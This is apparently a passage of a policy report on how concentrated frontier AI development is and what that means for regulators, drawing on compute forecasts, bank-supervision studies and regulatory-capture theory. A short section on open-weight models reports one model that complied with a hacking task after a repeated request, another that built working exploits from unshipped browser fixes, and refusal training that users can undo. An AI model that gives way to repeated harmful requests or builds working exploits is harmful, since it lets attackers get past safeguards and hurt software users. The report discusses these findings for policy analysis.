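Developers also find training methods that need fewer operations for the same result. Pilz and colleagues measure the combined effect of these methods and cheaper hardware as compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

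*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes two effects of more efficient computing. A given capability becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same money also buys every developer a better model, so those who spend the most remain ahead (the performance effect).

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, the rate researchers measured for image classifiers up to 2022, and chips provide 30% more compute per dollar each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations and $140 million today will take 10^25 operations and about $7 million in two and a half years. A leader that still spends $140 million will then get the equivalent of 19 times as much compute as it does now. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the example illustrates a weakness of fixed thresholds. As budgets grow,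 the thresholds cover more models, including some no longer near the frontier, while a new model with the capability that worried lawmakers can fall below them.

How much the leaders' advantage matters depends on the task. On some tasks, a small increase in compute gives a model a new ability, and only the largest developers can offer it until costs fall. On others, performance reaches a ceiling, as handwritten digit recognition did in the early 2000s, and smaller developers catch up. A lead may not protect the public. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

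Their model is conceptual, and they do not estimate the size of each effect. It assumes that every developer spends a constant amount and has equal access to better methods. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending fastest and may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The model also assumes that developers can use only models they have trained themselves, which is much less realistic now that downloadable models have spread.

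### Forecasts of how many models would pass the thresholds

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would keep dividing their training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

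| Group of models | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, cumulative | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations, cumulative | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It put the number at over 200 by the start of 2030.

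By mid-2025, the 33 known models above the lower threshold already fell within the range forecast for the end of the year. Progress above 10^26 was slower, with two models against a median forecast of seven by December. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5, released that summer, used less compute for its initial training than OpenAI's previous model, although the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, because a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding.

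The forecasts for 2026 are harder to check because developers have disclosed little about the training compute of their best closed models since early 2025. Regulators face the same problem unless a developer or its cloud provider reports the training runs.

There will also be far fewer companies than models. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list averaged almost three models each. At that ratio, 24 models above 10^26 operations would come from about nine developers, and 81 from about 30. The estimate of 30 is probably too high, because the leading developers keep adding new models. One of the 12, Inflection, stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 after Microsoft hired most of its staff.

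A regulator could keep the number of new models covered each year nearly constant by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for such a rule is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But older models would drop out of the rules without becoming safer, so the choice between a relative and a fixed threshold should depend on whether a danger comes from a model's absolute capability or from its lead over others.

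### Compute that frontier developers do not use

The five largest American developers used a little under 40% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was equivalent to about 10 million H100s, enough each month for roughly a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations if the owners used it for nothing else. So in principle, the hardware could support many more frontier developers.

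Most of this capacity is already used for other things, but its owners can reassign it. Outside estimates suggest that Meta divided its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Later that year Meta made frontier AI a priority, offered top researchers enormous pay and promised them as much compute as any rival had. Meta was already training large models, so this is evidence only of how quickly an owner can expand an existing AI laboratory. Amazon and Microsoft have frontier projects of their own, but little is publicly known about how much compute those projects use.

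Because the hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute, the most likely new frontier developers are companies that are already very powerful. If Microsoft and Amazon trained models as capable as Anthropic's, a regulator would have two more developers to watch, both of which it would already know.

An independent newcomer has to outbid OpenAI and Anthropic, which are taking a growing share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as its spending, its share of the world total would rise from about 7% to 11% in one year. SpaceXAI rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, so even a frontier developer with spare capacity may find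 it more profitable to supply a rival than to use the chips itself.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify the model. The number of people who can use a frontier model then no longer depends on how many companies can train one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its mid-2026 tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.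 GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model or ban a user, and users can often reverse the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when the request was repeated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users.

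Other estimates of the gap differ. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open models trailed closed ones by about three months in late 2025 and four months in early 2026. On its separate measure of cyber skills, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026. SemiAnalysis thinks the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new way to improve its models and closing as others copy it. If so, the narrower gap AISI found may not be the start of a trend. AISI does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

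Where these models come from also limits what Western regulators can do. The leading open models used to come mostly from Meta and now come from Chinese companies, according to Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). An American or European regulator can discourage local companies from hosting them but cannot order a Chinese developer to keep the weights private. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

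### Copying stronger models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer reach similar performance with less compute. Google has complained that someone prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to distill it, according to Fast Company Middle East.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters later quoted a US official saying Washington sees this as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, but distillation would help explain how companies with little compute stay so close to American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)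 estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, combined. Yet in mid-2026 Z.ai's model did as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as Anthropic's had four months earlier.

New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 3.6×10^24 operations, less than 4% of the 10^26 threshold. California's law has no such provision, and New York's amended definition of a frontier model follows California's. A company could therefore copy much of a frontier model's ability and still fall outside both laws.

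Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps followers get closer to the leader but not overtake it. The leader can also slow them by restricting access to its models or withholding its best one.

### Training across several sites

Splitting a training run between data centres would make it harder to find. With the newest chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 83 megawatts of IT power. If they were split evenly among ten sites, each site would need about 8 megawatts, well below the 25-megawatt limit that some Ohio towns adopted. But splitting a run is difficult because its chips constantly exchange data, and connections between sites are much slower than those inside a building.

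Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, although it owns the fast network that connects them. In the same year, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that lets each site work longer without communicating with the others. It cut communication 500-fold in tests on models far smaller than frontier ones. These techniques mostly help companies that already have the chips, because the run still takes 69 million chip-hours. They therefore weaken oversight that relies on monitoring sites and electricity use more than they increase the number of frontier developers.

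### Which risks stay with a few developers

New dangerous capabilities will probably keep appearing first at a handful of companies, at least through 2028. If each leading developer trains two models a year close to the largest size, Kumar and Manning's 15 models would come from seven or eight companies. The number could grow if investment spreads out. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 such models a year to 56. A regulator that wants to test a new capability before release should therefore still have few companies to deal with, although some will be Chinese.

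Risks that depend on running a model at enormous scale are also likely to remain limited to a few companies. Anyone can download an open model, but running millions of copies takes a very large number of chips. Hardware controls therefore remain useful against these risks even after a model's weights are public.

The number of developers stays small for much less time when one person with an ordinary budget can do the damage. Specialised biology models need so little compute that thresholds for general-purpose models never limited who could train them. Hacking ability first appears in large general-purpose models but then spreads quickly. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model that matches the hacking skills of December 2026's best closed models between April and July 2027.

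## The cost and quality of supervising a few large firms

If new dangerous capabilities keep appearing first at a handful of companies, a regulator will have few developers to supervise. AI regulators are too new to have a track record, so it is hard to test whether they would supervise a few developers better than a larger number. The best evidence comes from American bank supervision, where examiners record how many hours they spend on each bank.

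The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses twelve regional Reserve Banks to supervise companies that own banks. Each Reserve Bank has its own district and examiners, who review a bank's loans and risk controls and can order changes. Bank examination resembles overseeing a frontier developer more than writing rules does, because an examiner has to judge one firm's conduct from the inside.

### How supervisory hours grow with size

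*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) studied examiners' hours from 1998 to 2014 at about 770 bank companies with more than $1 billion in assets. Examiners averaged about 1,500 hours a year per company, or roughly three full-time examiners for every four companies. Hours rose almost in proportion to assets. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) had found a much slower rise, with hours growing as assets to the power 0.62.

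The hours that supervisors choose to spend may differ from the hours a bank needs. Supervisors worry more about large banks and may give them extra time for that reason. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore estimated how many hours it takes to hold a bank's risk at a given level:

H = k × A^α

H is the number of hours and A is the bank's assets. The factor k depends on how risky the bank is and how safe the supervisor wants it to be. If α is below 1, a bank twice as large needs less than twice the hours. The estimate of α was 0.52 for preventing severe stress, which means failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings. It was 0.60 for preventing outright failure and 0.76 for preventing very low profits, though 0.76 is not clearly below 1.

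With α at 0.7, a firm of size 10 needs 10^0.7, or about 5, units of hours, so ten such firms need about 50. One firm of size 100 needs 100^0.7, or about 25. The table shows the results for other values.

| α | Ten firms of size 10 | One firm of size 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 33 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 0.76 | 58 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

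Eisenbach and colleagues conclude that banks have not become too big to supervise, and that breaking them up would make them riskier unless supervisors received a much larger budget.

### Efficiency or neglect

Fewer hours per dollar of assets could mean that large banks are easier to supervise, or that examiners are missing things. The only way to tell is to see how often the banks later get into trouble. This is difficult because examiners spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. A bank with the middle rating of 3 received almost four times as many hours as an equally large bank with the best rating. This makes supervision look useless in a simple comparison, which showed no clear effect of hours on severe stress.

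To get around this, Eisenbach and colleagues looked for differences in supervisory hours that did not depend on a bank's own condition. A bank received less attention when other banks in its district needed more. The largest banks in each district received 86% more hours than similar banks elsewhere. Small, healthy banks with simple businesses needed an examination only every second year, so they received fewer hours in the year after an examination.

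All three comparisons suggested that supervision works. Doubling the hours spent supervising a bank cut its chance of severe stress in the following year by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 5.3%. For banks with poor ratings, the reduction was about 8 points. The estimate of α compares banks with the same chance of trouble, so if supervisors had neglected large banks, those banks would have had trouble more often and α would have been higher. The low values therefore suggest that supervision of large banks is efficient. But Eisenbach and colleagues note that large banks may also be safer for other reasons, such as lending to a wider range of customers.

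The banks that supervisors neglected were mostly small. After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisory hours rose by about 90% at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by about 20% at smaller banks. Risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so the average bank became riskier. Eisenbach (2016) likewise reported that when troubled banks need more supervision, supervisors take the hours from small banks rather than large ones.

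### Banks that rank first in their district

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied the extra attention that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive. The district boundaries have not changed since 1913, and bank sizes now differ widely between districts. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore rank near the top in one district and far down in another.

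Hirtle and colleagues counted a bank as top-ranked if it was among the five largest in its district or close in size to the fifth. They matched each one with two banks from other districts that were not top-ranked but were similar in size, complexity, type of business and market share. The top-ranked banks had an average rank of 4.3, compared with 10.6 for their matches, and received about twice as many supervisory hours.

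The top-ranked banks also took less risk than their matches. From 1991 to 2014, their share of loans on which borrowers had stopped paying was about a quarter lower, and their profits varied only 60% as much from quarter to quarter. The differences were largest in downturns. The top-ranked banks were about as profitable as their matches and did not grow significantly more slowly. In a separate estimate, 20% more hours of supervision reduced the variability of profits by 9% to 10%, which protected a bank about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital would.

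The evidence from share prices is less clear. A blog post by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that lower stock market risk came with a matching loss of returns, but the 2019 revision of their paper found no such loss. The paper measures how long supervision took, but not how good it was. A bank's rank could itself matter in ways that matching misses, for example if a leading local bank has more loyal customers. Studies of closed supervisory offices support the main result, finding that banks became riskier after nearby supervisors left.

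The study's most important limitation when applied to AI is that it leaves out the largest banks, because there are no similar banks to compare them with. The largest top-ranked bank in the matched sample had just under $100 billion in assets. Frontier developers resemble the excluded banks more than the included ones.

### What this implies for AI supervisors

AI supervision plausibly has economies of scale too. Examiners have to learn a developer's code, its testing methods and who makes its decisions, and this takes about as long whether the company uses 500,000 chips or 5 million. If supervising one developer properly takes at least eight specialists in areas such as biology, hacking and computer security, five developers need at least 40 people and thirty need at least 240. A new regulator could probably hire 40 specialists but would struggle to hire 240.

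The savings could be smaller than in banking because a bank spreads its risk by lending to more customers, while a developer with ten times the compute may train a more capable model, which needs more testing. Nobody can estimate α for AI yet, since that requires a long record of failures and near-failures, which banking has and AI lacks.

Extra hours of supervision can also be worth far more than they cost. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated that raising the budgets of the three main US bank supervisors by 1% would cost $47 million a year, and that the extra Federal Reserve hours alone would save roughly $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. If concentration halves the hours needed, oversight therefore improves only if the regulator keeps its staff and examines each firm more closely, rather than the government cutting the budget to save money.

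Supervisors can also fall behind when firms grow quickly. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the financial crisis, but the shortage of examiners did not return to its 2006 level until 2014. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that banks would have been about 10% less likely to get into trouble over the following years if the 2014 staff had been in place in 2007. AI developers are growing much faster than banks did, so a regulator that needs seven years to catch up will always be behind.

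### Fewer firms to compare

A regulator with many similar firms can judge each one by the others. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) shows how this gives monopolies a reason to cut costs. If a regulator sets a water company's price equal to the company's own costs, the company gains nothing by cutting them. If the price instead depends on what identical companies spend, a company that cuts its costs from £100 to £90 per customer keeps the £10. Every company has the same reason to save, so costs fall everywhere, and the regulator never has to work out what an efficient company would spend.

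Comparing companies' costs becomes less precise as the number of companies falls. Suppose that companies' costs typically differ from the true average by 10% for reasons unrelated to efficiency. The average of nine other companies is then accurate to about 3%, the average of four to 5%, and the cost of a single other company to 10%. If there is only one company in the industry, the regulator has nothing to compare it with.

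British law treats this as a reason to scrutinise mergers. When water companies merge, the CMA, the UK's competition authority, assesses whether the merger makes it harder for the water regulator, Ofwat, to compare companies' costs and service. In 2024 it objected on these grounds when Pennon, which owns several water businesses, bought the small supplier SES. The CMA found that Ofwat's cost models would probably become less precise. Ofwat explained that this would make it less confident about setting a strict benchmark, which suggests that regulators tend to demand less when they are unsure what good performance looks like.

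Pennon's merger with SES went ahead after Pennon offered to keep separate cost and performance records for SES, according to Utility Week. An AI regulator could copy this remedy by requiring Google to report separately on Google DeepMind, for example, or by requiring a developer that buys a competitor to keep publishing the competitor's safety results.

Comparing firms also has weaknesses. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, modelled two identical firms that deal repeatedly with a regulator. Both firms gain if they agree to report high costs, and the regulator then learns nothing by comparing them. The agreement is harder to maintain if the regulator rewards a firm that breaks it by reporting truthfully. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, showed that comparison may also discourage investment, because a firm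 that expects the regulator to take away the gains from a better method has little reason to develop it.

Five large American developers are enough for useful comparisons. If four report how often their models help with dangerous requests and the fifth says that nobody can measure this, the regulator can ask the fifth why it cannot do what the others did. Developers are rivals, so one may be willing to explain why another's excuse is wrong. But they hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods. If all five overlook the same danger, each will look normal next to the others. Comparison can identify the worst of the five, but it cannot show whether any of them is safe enough.

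When there are few firms, a regulator also has fewer to learn from. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that bank examiners may reduce risk partly by spreading good practice from one bank to another. An AI examiner who sees only two or three companies has less to pass on and depends more on those companies' own engineers to explain what is possible. Armstrong and Sappington (2006), reviewing research on regulated industries, argue that competition helps most where the regulator has little information, few resources and weak powers. Most AI supervisors fit that description, so they lose more than an experienced regulator would when the number of firms falls.

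### One large failure instead of several small ones

If ten independent firms each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that they all do. If one firm with the same 5% risk replaces them, failures become rarer but much larger. The expected loss is the same in both cases if damage is proportional to firm size, and higher for the single firm if damage grows faster than size.

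Bank supervisors behave as if the harm from a bank's distress grows faster than the bank's size. The hours they choose imply that they consider severe stress at a bank ten times larger about 15 times as bad, and failure about 25 times as bad. Eisenbach and colleagues caution that these weights reflect supervisors' choices, which may not match the true harm to society.

Their estimates allow a rough comparison of the gains and losses from concentration. Suppose ten equal banks merge into one and supervisors spend the same total hours on it as they did on the ten. Because the merged bank is easier to supervise, this has the same effect as tripling its hours, and its chance of severe stress falls from 5.3% to about 2.8%. On the supervisors' own weights, stress at the merged bank is about 1.5 times as bad as stress at all ten small banks together. The expected damage is therefore about 20% lower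 after the merger. This small advantage depends on applying an estimate for modest changes in hours to a tripling, and it disappears if supervisors cut their hours because the merged bank needs fewer.

A company's size is a poorer guide to the damage it could cause in AI than in banking. A model that helps someone build a weapon could do as much harm coming from a small developer as from a large one. Having several developers is also less beneficial than having several banks, because each developer that reaches a dangerous capability is another possible source of an accident or a leak. A monopoly on frontier models would reduce the number of places where something could go wrong but would leave the public dependent on one company's judgement.

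### Fines that small firms cannot pay

Large firms are easier to deter with financial penalties. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. A firm with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, since it cannot lose more than it has. Such a firm takes too little care and engages in too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

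Suppose an AI accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $100 million. A developer with $10 billion that must pay for any harm it causes will take it. A developer with $2 billion will not, because the precaution cuts its expected payment by only 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. A developer needs at least $5 billion before the precaution pays for itself.

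This threshold depends on the liability rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, so a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, while one that skips it has a 2% chance of losing everything it has. The precaution is then worthwhile for any developer with more than $2.5 billion, half the earlier threshold. But a negligence rule works only if a court can tell what proper care is, which is difficult in a field where standards are still forming.

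Governments can also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such requirements can improve behaviour but may keep out small firms that ought to operate. Insurance helps most when the insurer can check how careful the firm is, and otherwise it weakens the firm's reason to be careful. AI insurers would have as much trouble judging a model's safety as regulators do.

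The largest developers have enough money for the threat of paying damages to matter, but the law has to set penalties that are large relative to their resources. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. No developer could pay for the worst accidents that regulators worry about, such as an engineered pandemic, so even the largest firms would take too little care if damages were their only incentive.

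### Firms that authorities hesitate to punish

Size also protects firms from punishment when their collapse would hurt others. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen employed about 85,000 people when US prosecutors charged it in 2002 with destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left, and the firm had largely collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. Prosecutors became more cautious about charging large companies.

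HSBC became the best-known example of a bank that critics called "too big to jail". In 2012 it admitted to failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money, paid $1.9 billion and avoided a criminal conviction. A few months later Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that the size of some banks made them hard to prosecute, because a charge might damage the economy. He later said that no company was too big to jail.

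Later cases partly support Holder's second statement. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014 and kept operating. Prosecutors had first checked with bank regulators that the banks would not lose their licences if they pleaded guilty. So the authorities could convict a large bank, but only after making sure the conviction would not destroy it.

Hirtle and colleagues found that top-ranked banks received more attention from supervisors than similar banks did, but no more formal orders. Supervisors may have solved problems in conversation before an order was needed. They may instead have been reluctant to act against important local banks, but the top-ranked banks were less risky, which makes that less likely.

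Many businesses build products on a frontier developer's models, cloud companies have built data centres to meet its orders, and the government may depend on it as well. These ties give officials reasons to settle for a fine instead of a harsher penalty that could cause the developer to collapse, even though its collapse would not cause a run on other companies as a bank's can, since its customers have no deposits to lose.

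A regulator can suspend a model more easily when its customers have alternatives. If there were five developers, customers could switch to another model without stopping work for long, but if there were only one or two, they might have nowhere to go. An AI law could require developers to plan for this by showing how customers would move to another model if a regulator ordered theirs offline, much as large American banks must file plans for how they could fail without damaging the financial system.

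## Why a few large firms find it easier to influence a regulator

A regulator needs fewer staff to supervise five developers than thirty, but five developers can also organise against the regulator more easily. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in industries such as oil, trucking and telephones. Their explanation starts with why people who want the same thing often fail to work for it.

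### Why small groups organise and large ones often don't

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that groups do not necessarily pursue their shared interests as individuals pursue their own. A tariff on imported wheat raises the price every wheat farmer receives, including those who paid nothing towards the campaign for it. One farmer's contribution makes almost no difference to whether the tariff passes. A farmer who cares only about income will therefore keep the money and hope that others pay, which economists call free-riding. If every farmer does this, nobody campaigns, even though they would all gain from the tariff.

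Free-riding is a smaller problem in small groups. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson compared groups of identical members. In a group of ten, each member receives a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a small group also notice when one of them stops contributing, so they can bargain with each other.

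Large groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards for members who contribute or penalties for those who don't. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations collect dues through the cooperatives and insurance companies that their members use. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed rarely have such incentives.

Suppose a weaker safety rule would save five AI developers $500 million in total and cause $1 billion of expected harm, spread over 250 million people. Each developer would gain $100 million on average, which is a strong reason to lobby, while each member of the public would have an expected loss of $4, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon reading about the rule.

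### Lobbying as a shared good

A simple calculation shows how much the number of firms can matter. Suppose N equal firms want the same rule, which would be worth 100 to the industry as a whole. If they spend L on lobbying in total, their chance of getting the rule is L/(L + 4), so each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A firm that contributes x expects to gain

(100/N) × L/(L + 4) − x

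An extra dollar raises the chance of success by 4/(L + 4)², but the firm receives only 1/N of the benefit. It therefore stops paying when

(100/N) × 4/(L + 4)² = 1

Solving for L gives L = √(400/N) − 4. A single firm spends 16 and has an 80% chance of success. Four firms spend 6 between them and have a 60% chance. With 25 firms, nobody spends anything, because a firm would get back only a dollar from the first dollar it spent.

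The industry would gain most by spending 16 in total, regardless of how many firms it had. If four firms agreed to pay 4 each, every firm could expect to gain 16, compared with 13.5 without an agreement. But a firm that broke the agreement while the other three paid could expect 18.75. Four firms that deal with each other for years can notice when one stops paying its share and retaliate, and a trade association can collect dues from all of them. Such agreements are harder to maintain among 25 firms.

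Firms are seldom equal. In this example, a firm that receives a share s of the gain is willing to raise total spending to √(400s) − 4, so the largest firm pays for everything and the others add nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and noted that it is less extreme in practice. If the gain were divided in proportion to compute, OpenAI, with 28% of the top five developers' total, would spend about 6.6, while five equal firms would together spend 4.9. Counting firms can therefore mislead, because an industry with dozens of tiny firms and one firm that receives 36% of the gain would spend 8, more than four equal firms would.

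The result depends on influence costing the same per unit however much a firm buys. That is plausible for lobbyists and advertisements but not for votes or visits from constituents. If a firm's cost is instead half the square of its effort, total effort is about 5 regardless of the number of equal firms. This may help explain why farmers, who are numerous and spread across many electoral districts, often have so much influence. Frontier developers have few employees who vote and rely more on money and expertise, so their small number is probably an advantage.

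### Regulation that an industry wants

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), applied similar reasoning to regulators. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, whereas most economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. In his account, an industry offers a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or jobs for party workers, in return for the regulation it wants. Voters seldom object, because what they could save by opposing each policy isn't worth the effort of finding out about it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is the main source of the idea.

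Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, rules that weaken substitutes for its products, and help in fixing prices. Barriers are often worth more than cash. US limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year at the time, and $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the industry.

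Regulators made heavy use of their control over entry. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although freight traffic grew enormously. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

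Stigler was more cautious about concentration, calling it only a plausible conjecture that concentrated industries can spend more on campaigns for legislation. His article's statistical evidence is weak. Occupations generally obtained licensing laws earlier where they had more members or where more of them lived in large cities, but over half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Regulation also often favoured the smaller firms in an industry, so an industry's influence over its regulator does not always get its largest firm what it wants. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%.

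Critics have also argued that Stigler claimed too much. A retrospective article in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses, and its main example is his sentence about "acquired" regulation.

### What opposing groups can prevent

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explained why industries seldom get everything they want. A politician who needs support from both producers and consumers will set a price between the competitive price and the one a monopoly would charge.

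Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers would take 100 units if it were free and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopoly would charge $50. Raising the price from zero to $5 gives the industry $475 and costs consumers about $488. Raising it from $45 to $50 gives the industry only $25 more and costs consumers about $263. A politician who allows that last increase therefore gets very little gratitude from the industry and a good deal of anger from everybody else.

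Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, described politics as a contest between pressure groups. A policy's deadweight cost is the amount by which the losers' losses exceed the winners' gains. In the price example, it is $13 for the first step and $238 for the last. A higher deadweight cost discourages the groups that benefit from a policy from pressing for it and encourages the groups that pay for it to oppose it, so very wasteful policies should be harder to keep in place.

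In the lobbying example, the same opposition protects the public much better against a divided industry than against a single firm. The 4 in L/(L + 4) can stand for the strength of the opposition. If opponents press four times as hard, it becomes 16, and total spending becomes √(1600/N) − 16. A single firm then spends 24 and still has a 60% chance of success. Four firms spend only 4, and their chance is 20%, down from 60% under the weaker opposition. Seven or more firms spend nothing.

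Opponents also have to organise, which Becker's theory makes easier to overlook. Ando tested the theory in *Do interest groups compete?*, using pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but the data did not support the hypothesis that they responded to each other's pressure. This is only one field, but it suggests that lobbying by an industry does not automatically prompt opposition.

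Even a rule that benefits the public can strengthen the largest firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a later essay in which Peltzman gives the example of US drug rules, whose costs large companies can bear more easily than small innovators can. The financial reforms of 2010 similarly drove many smaller banks out of business. A large developer might therefore welcome strict AI rules that apply to everyone. California's revenue test reduces this danger by exempting smaller developers from the fuller duties.

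### When firms want opposite rules

Firms in the same industry do not always want the same thing. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021), in *Political Power and Market Power*, distinguish rules that help every existing firm, such as a tariff on imports, from decisions that help one firm at another's expense, such as the outcome of a legal dispute between them.

In one model, two firms choose how much to sell and how much to pay a regulator for favourable rules. The regulator cares about both the payments and public welfare. If the firms want the same rule, a merger raises their combined lobbying because neither can leave the other to lobby for it. The formulas imply an increase of about 27% to 30%. If the firms want opposite rules, a merger cuts their lobbying by about half because they no longer have to pay to stop the regulator from siding with the other.

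Suppose instead that several firms each want a rule worth 100 that only one can have, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of total spending. With two firms, each spends 25. With N equal firms, total spending is 100 × (N − 1)/N. The table compares this with the earlier example, in which the firms wanted the same rule and the opposition had a strength of 4.

| Equal firms | Total spending, same rule | Chance of getting it | Total spending, opposite rules |
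|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 72% | 50 |
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 75 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 55% | 80 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 37% | 90 |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 96 |

Total spending on lobbying is a poor measure of an industry's power, because firms may spend heavily to lobby against each other, and much of that spending cancels out. In the United States, mergers have on average been followed by more lobbying, which suggests that merging firms mostly want the same rules.

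Frontier developers probably have some interests in common and others that conflict. All of them would benefit from lower penalties or a law that limited their liability. But a company that publishes its models' weights and one that sells access to closed models would want opposite rules on open-weight models. A regulator is in a stronger position on issues that divide the developers, and a merger between developers would leave fewer of those issues.

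### Market power and political power feeding each other

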